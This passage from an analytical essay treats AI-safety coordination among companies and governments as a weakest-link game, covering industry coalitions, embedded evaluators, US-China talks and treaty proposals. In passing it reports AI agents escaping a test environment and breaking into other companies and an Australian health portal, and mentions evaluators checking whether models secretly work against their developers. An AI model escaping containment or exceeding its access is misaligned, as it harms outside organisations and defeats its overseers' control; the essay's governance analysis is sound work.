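A simple example shows the difference between the two cases. Suppose a company can either race or take care. If it races while all its rivals take care, it gains a commercial advantage worth A. If it takes care while a rival races, it loses A. If it and a rival both race, it neither gains nor loses. If any company races, the company also expects harm worth L, for example from an accident that damages the whole industry, and this harm is the same however many companies race.

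Taking care is then the better choice if the chance that all rivals take care is greater than A/L. This is the threshold from the weakest-link game, with the commercial advantage replacing the cost of effort and the harm replacing the return on effort. The next table shows how confident each company must be that each of the others will take care if six companies decide independently.

| Advantage divided by harm (A/L) | Trust needed in each of five rivals |
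|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Above 1 | No amount is enough |

In the last row, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. People who disagree about which game the companies are playing are therefore largely disagreeing about the sizes of A and L, which nobody has measured.

A may be large. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and every new capability can help justify their valuations. L may also be large, but much of the harm would fall on other people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that a swarm of badly behaved AI agents could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage across the internet. The company that built the swarm would bear only part of that loss unless courts made it pay for the rest.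 Liability for accidents would raise L, which might turn a prisoner's dilemma into a problem that trust can solve.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has implied that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary, citing Meta's delay of one of its own models (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The delay is evidence that a company can hold back a product without waiting for an agreement. Such delays might be enough if careless companies mainly harmed themselves, but one company's carelessness can also harm others. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Neither could have prevented this by delaying its own products.

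The members of these coalitions are organisations, whereas most of the laboratory players were individuals. Francesco Feri, Bernd Irlenbusch and Matthias Sutter (2010) compared teams with individuals in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*. More than 800 participants played coordination games, including weakest-link games, either alone or in teams of three that agreed on their choices by electronic chat. The teams coordinated much more efficiently than the individuals. This is mildly encouraging for companies, but the members of each team shared the same interests, and a company's investors, managers and safety researchers may not.

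### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, the earliest of the three attempts, most resembles Weber's growing groups. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), the founders wanted to promote safety research, independent evaluations and best practices, and they invited other companies to join.

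To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of commitment to safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must also provide evidence of its ability and publicly acknowledge that frontier models carry risks. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can be nearly a year behind the leaders and still qualify. The Forum says it chose this broad definition to include more potential contributors.

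These criteria work somewhat like Salmon and Weber's entry exam. But companies may gain by cutting corners, so members need evidence of what a candidate does when safety is expensive. Acknowledging the risks is so easy that it provides little evidence of this.

The safety criterion also has a disadvantage, since a capable but careless developer should fail it but may pose the greatest risk to everyone else. Excluding that developer does not protect the members, because it can keep building models. Admitting it would give the members more influence over it, but membership would then be a less reliable sign of a company's standards.

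The Forum also lacks the visible record that Weber's informed entrants had. The founders' announced goals do not set a level of effort for each member, so Amazon and Meta had no minimum to observe before they joined. The group grew slowly from a small core, but that core had no comparable success to show newcomers. The six companies may get used to working together through joint research, which could build trust in other ways, but they cannot learn from it whether they would all delay a profitable model.

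### The Seoul commitments

The governments that convened the Seoul summit in May 2024 sought a broad group of companies. On the summit's opening day, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The companies promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

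The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted four additional companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It also counted 12 companies that had published the kind of policy the commitments call for.

Twelve out of 20 is a respectable share for a voluntary promise, and it would be a good result if safety depended on the average company. If safety depends on the least careful company, the signatories that had published nothing matter more. This distinction applies to any broad coalition, because adding members can increase the number of good policies without raising the lowest standard among them.

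Publication made it easy to see which companies had kept this part of the promise. But the commitments gave signatories no way to respond comparable to excluding low performers, as in Riedl and colleagues' experiment. Readers also can't tell from a published policy whether the company follows it. Each company decides which risks it considers intolerable, so two companies may both keep their promises while working to quite different standards.

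The coalition also began with a discouraging record. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a late April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves. A cautious company might have doubted that others would keep the new commitments, since the latest evidence on such promises was less than a month old and mostly negative.

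### A promise to pause that depends on rivals

The Seoul commitments rely on each company holding back a dangerous model even if its competitors do not. Anthropic had made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

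This makes sense in a weakest-link game, since a company that pauses while its rivals race may lose its position without making the industry much safer. But Anthropic's condition depends on its lead, not on how careful its rivals are. A company with a large lead loses less by pausing, so the condition corresponds to a small A in the illustration above, whereas a player in a weakest-link game responds to a high chance that the others will cooperate.

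This makes it hard to build a coalition around the rule. If every company adopted it, at most one would have to pause, because two companies cannot both be ahead of each other. When several companies are close together, as they are likely to be in a race, none would pause, even if all would prefer to pause together. Companies could avoid this problem by each promising to pause if all the other leading developers did too. Such a promise would resemble treaties that take effect only after enough countries join, and each company could make it with little risk.

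The effect of the change on other companies depends on how they had regarded the old pledge. Suppose six companies face a threshold of one half. If one of them will certainly take care, each of the others needs a trust of 0.84 in each of its four remaining rivals. Without that certainty, it needs a trust of 0.87 in each of its five rivals, so the direct effect is small. The effect on expectations could be larger, because a company known for its caution has now relaxed a promise under intense competition, and others may expect this to happen again. In Weber's session 1, players learned to expect the minimum to fall, and that expectation led to further falls.

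### From an open letter to an accord

The incident at Hugging Face led to a new attempt in the summer of 2026. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28. Its signatories, who included senior executives, wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

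OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt, and his company endorsed preparing for this. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement and argues that companies must lay the groundwork early, because otherwise they will have to coordinate by much worse means or not at all. Weakest-link experiments, in which large groups have difficulty recovering from a low minimum, give his argument some support.

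Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress now. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

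Amodei explained that under pacing, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Companies would not have to halt all training. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he agreed with Amodei. The first step was a sensible place to begin because going first is much less risky than it would be for a slowdown. A company that admits evaluators while its rivals do not loses some secrecy, but it does not have to stop working. The evaluators could also later help each company check whether the others were slowing down. The groups in Kamijo and colleagues' experiment similarly did better when they started with a small,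 safe step and could move on only after everyone had managed it. Amodei's plan has no such condition, however, and he writes that companies need not take the steps strictly in order.

On September 29 the coalition appeared to grow quickly. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page White House accord asks each company to do four things:

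- Maintain internal controls over its models.
- Have an internal team check that the controls work.
- Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator.
- Make an independent committee of its board responsible for oversight.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

The accord's signatories and the Forum's members overlap only partly. Four of the Forum's six members signed the accord. Microsoft, a Forum founder, did not, although its chief executive attended the meeting. Nvidia and xAI signed but are not Forum members. Because a company can belong to one group of careful developers and not the other, it is harder to say which companies are in the core and what membership means.

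IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the companies' commitment to the controls and audits whether or not the law requires them. On paper this is stronger than a promise that depends on what rivals do. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, the accord does not create a common auditor or specify one method of testing, so each company can largely decide what counts as keeping the promise. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. It may become one, but in September the six companies had not agreed on how strict the controls should be.

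### Embedded evaluators as a source of history

Outsiders cannot easily see how much effort a company puts into safety. If evaluators working inside each company reported what they found, their reports might show a coalition the lowest effort among its members, as Weber did for his groups by writing the minimum on the board. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic's commitment to this access as permanent. Amodei considers evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

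The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

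Later agreements gave evaluators more freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's terms at Anthropic, announced on October 15. OpenAI signed with METR and three other organisations on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers.

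| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Findings from staff interviews need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
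| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Two reports, including questions Apollo could not assess |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR may publicly question them | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention that promise. If he is right, the accord may have given OpenAI a lower standard to meet, because it calls for an external evaluator without specifying how much access the evaluator must have. But the arrangement is a first phase, and Mowshowitz hopes it will lead to something better.

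Whether members keep their promises matters a great deal in a young coalition. Fehr's merged groups tended to succeed when players soon began to do what they had announced, and to fail when they did not. The AI companies are at a similar stage, and how fully they carry out their first promises may affect how seriously rivals take the next ones.

The evaluators' reports would need to cover the same questions about every company to serve as an observed history. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims and report the results publicly. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether models attempted this during internal use. If evaluators at other companies tested the same claims, readers could see which company was doing worst. Each company currently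 chooses its own evaluators, and Anthropic is developing three levels of access with different rights to publish. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish, so a favorable report from one of them should reassure rivals less than a favorable report from METR.

The reports would also have to cover conduct that directly affects pace. Rivals would want to know whether a company finished its safety tests before using a new model internally, whether it followed its published policy even when that caused delays, and how it responded to incidents. Amodei already supports this in principle, since he says that evaluators should report incidents and check whether companies keep their commitments.

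A report can still be useful with its evidence redacted, since Weber's players saw only the minimum and not the reasons for it. But evaluators must be free to publish a verdict on each claim and to list the claims they could not test. They would also have to report on fixed dates, including when the results were good. If a report appears only after a company has agreed to it, a missing report may mean a problem, a dispute over wording or nothing at all.

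If evaluators leave too many violations unreported, a clean report could fail to create enough trust for companies to cooperate. Suppose each company is believed to have a 70 percent chance of keeping to a standard, and evaluators never accuse a company that does. If they report four out of five violations, a clean report raises this estimate to 92 percent. That is enough in the group of six with a threshold of one half, where each company needs 87 percent trust in each rival. If limited access or redactions keep evaluators from reporting more than half of violations, a clean report raises the estimate to only 82 percent, and a company that relies on it should still race.

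The reports must also be public, so that the companies' conduct becomes common knowledge among them. Under the accord, evaluators report to a committee of the company's board, which may help that company correct its mistakes but does not help a rival decide whether to slow down. Public reports that name each company would also show which one had fallen behind, which Caparrós and colleagues' teams could not find out when their minimum fell.

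METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be best placed to apply the same test to more than one company. But according to the Reuters report, the measures under discussion to protect trade secrets included barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. If different people examine each company, they will need a detailed common method for their results to be comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI are also only two of the accord's six signatories, so even perfect reports on both would leave a cautious company uncertain about the other four.

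How long the evaluators stay also matters. Apollo's first assessment at OpenAI lasts four months. In the Amsterdam experiment on firing, many workers reduced their effort as soon as their probation ended. OpenAI might still behave well after the evaluators leave, but rivals would have less reason to rely on that without outside checks.

### What a company loses by falling short

A visible failure affects behaviour only if somebody responds to it, as partners and managers did in the laboratory. The Seoul commitments and the accord are voluntary, so neither imposes a fine or other legal penalty on a company that fails to do what it promised.

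*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes a less formal penalty. When somebody accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a race to the top.

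In the earlier illustration, losing good researchers would reduce the advantage from racing and therefore how much trust a company needs. The mechanism also affects companies that never joined a coalition, because they compete for the same people. But it works only for practices that candidates know and care about, and the evidence for it is one chief executive's account of his own recruiting. Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates might cite a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

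Amodei admits that a race to the top works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that the resulting standards are still far too low to justify this speedup. If he is right, Anthropic's example may raise the other companies' effort while making the task more dangerous, and the added danger could outweigh the added effort.

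Companies could agree on stronger penalties, such as refusing to share safety research with a member that failed an audit. Agreeing to slow down would be harder because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. One company in the core can match a safeguard that another announces, as Altman did with embedded evaluators, but a joint limit on the speed of research would probably need official permission.

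In his November essay, Amodei therefore proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI. His fifth principle was to pace frontier development more generally. Such a law would apply to careless companies whether or not they wanted to join a coalition, and it could hurt companies that fall short more than any loss of recruits would.

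Even with a law, outsiders would still need to see what companies actually do. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game. He also believes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect. If well-meaning companies withhold some access, a reluctant company will probably give only what the law explicitly requires.

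## Coalitions of governments on AI safety

A national law binds only the companies that one government can reach, and a careless developer abroad may still harm everyone. Governments have so far tried to cooperate on this in two main ways. Nine countries and the European Union set up a network of technical institutes in 2024, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI risks. Neither arrangement excludes anyone for low safety standards, but several researchers have proposed agreements that would. None of these plans draws on the weakest-link experiments, so the comparisons here are inferences.

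### Institutes that test models together

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI models and develops better ways to test them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

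The network's work doesn't depend on its weakest member, so starting with ten members at once was not the problem it would be for a weakest-link group. If one institute runs a poor test, the others can still use their own results, and a good method from any institute helps them all. The network is closer to Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, under which a large group does no harm but members may be tempted to leave the work to others.

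In the first joint test, experts from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for its general knowledge, command of several languages and tendency to make things up when answering from a given text. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The institutes published their findings, so governments considering joining could read them.

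Such a government would learn how certain models performed and how hard it is to make tests comparable, but not what each member demands of its own developers. Entrants in Weber's experiment could see how much effort the existing members were making from the minimum that Weber wrote on the board. The network publishes nothing like it, so its record is of little help to a government that wants to know whether others would make their companies hold back a dangerous model.

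The members have also moved away from the word "safety". The United Kingdom renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. That year the Trump administration also turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Membership of a measurement network is weaker evidence of a government's commitment to safety than membership of a safety network. Still, the new names do not prove that the work has changed, and any safety agreement would need good measurements. The narrower purpose may also have helped to keep the United States involved.

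FedScoop reports that the American institute's consortium of companies, universities and other organisations grew from about 200 members to about 280, while the agency in charge published no records of its meetings or achievements. Newcomers therefore had little public information about what the group had done. The consortium will now admit organisations with relevant technical skills on a first-come, first-served basis. This requirement, like part of the Frontier Model Forum's entry criteria, tests a candidate's ability but not its conduct.

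Finlay (2026), who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, suggests in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* linking the institutes to the United Nations' Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers that all 193 member states established. Finlay compares the present situation to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. A common scale would be useful to a coalition because governments cannot compare their efforts without one, but they would still have to let somebody measure those efforts.

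### The United States and China as a core of two

The United States and China have the strongest AI developers, so they are an obvious core for a safety coalition. President Trump has portrayed them as the only leading players, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Pairs did far better than larger groups in the experiments, so a core of two has an advantage if it is large enough to matter.

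In September 2026, trade talks between the US and China included a dialogue on AI for the first time. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the announcement by China's commerce ministry. Shortly afterwards, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are only a few sentences long and set no safety standard. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and expected the next exchange "by November". The Chinese text called them an AI dialogue and put the next exchange "in November".

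In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that for the channel to work, each government would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo suggests that an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country might qualify, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

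Chinese negotiators seem to have had similar questions in mind. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three topics for November, partly on the basis of a conversation with someone involved in the talks:

- How to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control.
- Which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.
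- How to give more countries a voice.

The second topic goes further than the official texts, because it includes a response to a broken promise.

On November 10, however, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical-level conversations but there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, sounded more hopeful that day. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

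Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent described a more specific understanding, that a human should be involved in any decision to begin a major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major.

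Public reports up to November 28 do not establish whether the promised November exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed it for November 27. On November 24, *中美人工智能對話，下一步該谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described it as planned for later in the month.

So far the United States and China resemble Fehr's merged groups when players announced their intentions more than they resemble Weber's pairs. Those pairs could see their results and had a record of success before anyone joined them. The United States and China have exchanged announcements but have no agreed standard to meet and no common way to check whether the other has met it. An incident channel could help, but it would mainly carry bad news. A year without reports could mean that nothing had gone wrong, that a company had not told its government,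 or that one government had not told the other.

Other countries would learn even less from a private channel. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes an alternative that about 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed in October 2026. They want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of significant security incidents that would eventually become public. A country considering joining a coalition could then see how often each member's systems had escaped control, although members with stricter reporting rules might look worse than members that overlooked their incidents.

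An agreement between the Chinese and American governments would also depend on more than two players, because each government would have to answer for several competing companies, and companies in other countries might build a dangerous system too. If the two governments trusted each other completely but two other countries could also cause a disaster, each government would need to be 71 percent sure that each of those countries would cooperate to reach a threshold of one half.

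The larger obstacle may be what each government expects to gain by getting ahead. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins". If he is right, the advantage from racing may be larger than the expected harm, which would put the two governments in a prisoner's dilemma. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, but that talking could help both governments understand the risks. If both governments came to expect more harm from a race, trust between them would begin to matter.

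### Three plans that penalise staying out

If trust is not enough, a coalition can impose economic penalties on countries that stay outside. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's rules for its own developers, and how it enforces them, meet an international standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them the specialised chips that AI requires.

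Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to apply both restrictions to be certified itself. Each new member would then close another market to the countries still outside, so the penalty for staying out would grow with the coalition. This could create the kind of tipping that Heal and Kunreuther describe, even if a larger coalition did not by itself make anyone safer.

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, drafted a much stricter agreement in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses "superintelligence" in its older sense of AI that far surpasses people, not in Trump's. The draft would prohibit training any model with more than 10^24 calculations, fewer than the largest models of 2023 are estimated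 to have used. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict some research, because better methods would let developers build more dangerous models with the same number of calculations.

Both plans become much weaker if the leading AI countries refuse to take part. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes starting without them. The paper defines middle powers as countries that cannot win a race to superintelligence but together have considerable economic and diplomatic weight.

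| | Trager and colleagues | MIRI's team | Amadori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | Countries willing to found the organisation | The United States and China | Middle powers |
| How others join | By passing an assessment of their national rules | By accepting the same limits and monitoring | By renouncing superintelligence and accepting checks |
| What non-members lose | Sales of goods made with AI, and possibly access to chips | Access to AI chips and the equipment to make them | Trade with members, especially in AI technology |
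| How members check compliance | The organisation examines national regulators | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence | Mutual verification and monitoring of outsiders |
| If a capable country stays out | It loses customers but can continue its work | Members apply sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force | Members increase economic pressure and act together to deter it |

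The certification plan is the easiest to join, since countries can keep their AI industries and do not have to let foreign inspectors into every company. It also leaves the most risk in place. It covers only civilian AI, so a country could hold a certificate and still run a careless military programme. The organisation would also judge a country's regulators, who may not know what their companies are doing. Triolo's point about incident reports applies here too, because a government can't pass on information it doesn't have.

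MIRI's draft comes closest to treating AI as a weakest-link problem, since it assumes that one superintelligence anywhere could be fatal for everyone. Its core would contain the two countries that others are least able to pressure. But this core would have to form without any record of cooperation at such a high level of effort, and MIRI's team admits that the political will does not yet exist. Kamijo and colleagues' results suggest starting with a small shared obligation and an agreed next step once both sides have met it. Anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger would reply that there may not be enough time to build up gradually.

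The middle powers have the opposite problem, because they could agree fairly easily but their agreement would hardly raise the minimum level of safety. Most of them are not in the AI race, so they would give up little, and a superpower would learn little from watching them keep the agreement. Their strength would come from what they buy and sell. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. A middle-power coalition would therefore be more like a group of customers and suppliers who set conditions for doing business than like Weber's core, which attracted others through its success.

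A trade penalty could make caution a country's best choice whatever other countries did, just as a large enough reward for choosing 7 could make 7 the best choice in Weber's game. The penalty would have to exceed what the country expected to gain by racing. Middle powers would struggle to impose a penalty that large on a government that expects the winner to take everything.

### What exclusion can keep out

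Trager and colleagues use civil aviation as one of their models. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the United States can refuse entry to airlines from countries that do not meet them. Finlay cites the same organisation as proof that shared rules can greatly reduce accidents. Refusing entry both penalises an airline and protects the United States, since an unsafe aircraft kept out of American airspace cannot crash there. An import ban gives no such protection against an AI system that can act over the internet.

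Recent incidents show that borders do little to contain AI risks. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia. Australia and the United States are allies and were both founding members of the institute network, so no coalition would have considered excluding either. Trade restrictions would not have kept the agent out.

Chips are a partial exception. A country that cannot get enough of them may be unable to train or run the most dangerous systems, so withholding chips can protect members, much as partner choice did, by reducing the harm an outsider can cause. This protection is incomplete because an outsider can still be careless with the chips it has, and better methods may let it do more with them.

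The United States already restricts chip sales to China. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced one that Chinese buyers can get with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On November 16, 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department also limited China's ability to rent computing power from data centres abroad.

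These measures may slow China down, but unlike exclusion in the experiments, they give it no reason to be more careful. Riedl and colleagues' players could win back their partners by raising their effort, and most of those excluded for low effort did. Nobody has publicly offered China better chips in return for stricter safety standards. Bessent presents the American lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, and Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its advantage.

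Countries that do join a coalition also need to gain something. Access to computing power would attract those without much of their own. But at the press conference where he announced the joint guardrails, Trump also said that he would not let American companies build data centres outside the United States. If he carried this out, a coalition could promise friendly countries less access, which would reduce the advantage of joining.

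### Whether outsiders build their own supply

The main argument against withholding chips is that it pushes outsiders to make their own. Trump made this argument when he said that if the United States does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Once an outsider has its own supply, the coalition can no longer threaten to cut it off, and it no longer knows how many chips the outsider has. MIRI's plan would suffer most, because it relies on knowing where the world's chips are.

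Bessent replies that this takes a long time. He told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build up their own chip industry, and that they were "probably many years behind". As the official defending the policy, he has an interest in this estimate. The lack of orders also supports the other side. If Chinese companies are turning down chips they are allowed to buy, China has already decided not to depend on American suppliers, and looser rules might not change that.

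The longer a country would need to build its own chip supply, the more reason it has to join the coalition. Suppose a country would pay 4 units a year to meet the coalition's standards and would lose 10 units a year from exclusion until it had its own chips. Over 20 years, joining costs 80 units. Staying out costs 50 if the country needs five years to build its own supply and 120 if it needs twelve, so joining is cheaper only if it needs more than eight. However, the costs of exclusion come early, and governments tend to care more about the near future. If the country discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, joining is cheaper even if it needs only five years.

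In either case, the threat weakens every year, which is a reason to offer access in exchange for standards soon, if at all. The calculation also assumes that the country believes the offer. A government that expects its rival to restrict chips regardless will build its own supply without comparing the costs.

Outsiders can also retaliate, as Barrett and Dannenberg expected of countries facing a climate club's tariffs. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the new American restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China has strong ways to retaliate, including its control over rare earths. It had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. When each side can deny the other something important, the side that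 does less on safety will not necessarily lose more.

The two governments have so far kept this dispute separate from their talks on AI risks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China opposed the November 16 rules but that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks three days later. Keeping the two issues separate protects the new talks from the chip dispute, but neither side can then use chips to reward the other for better safety standards. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
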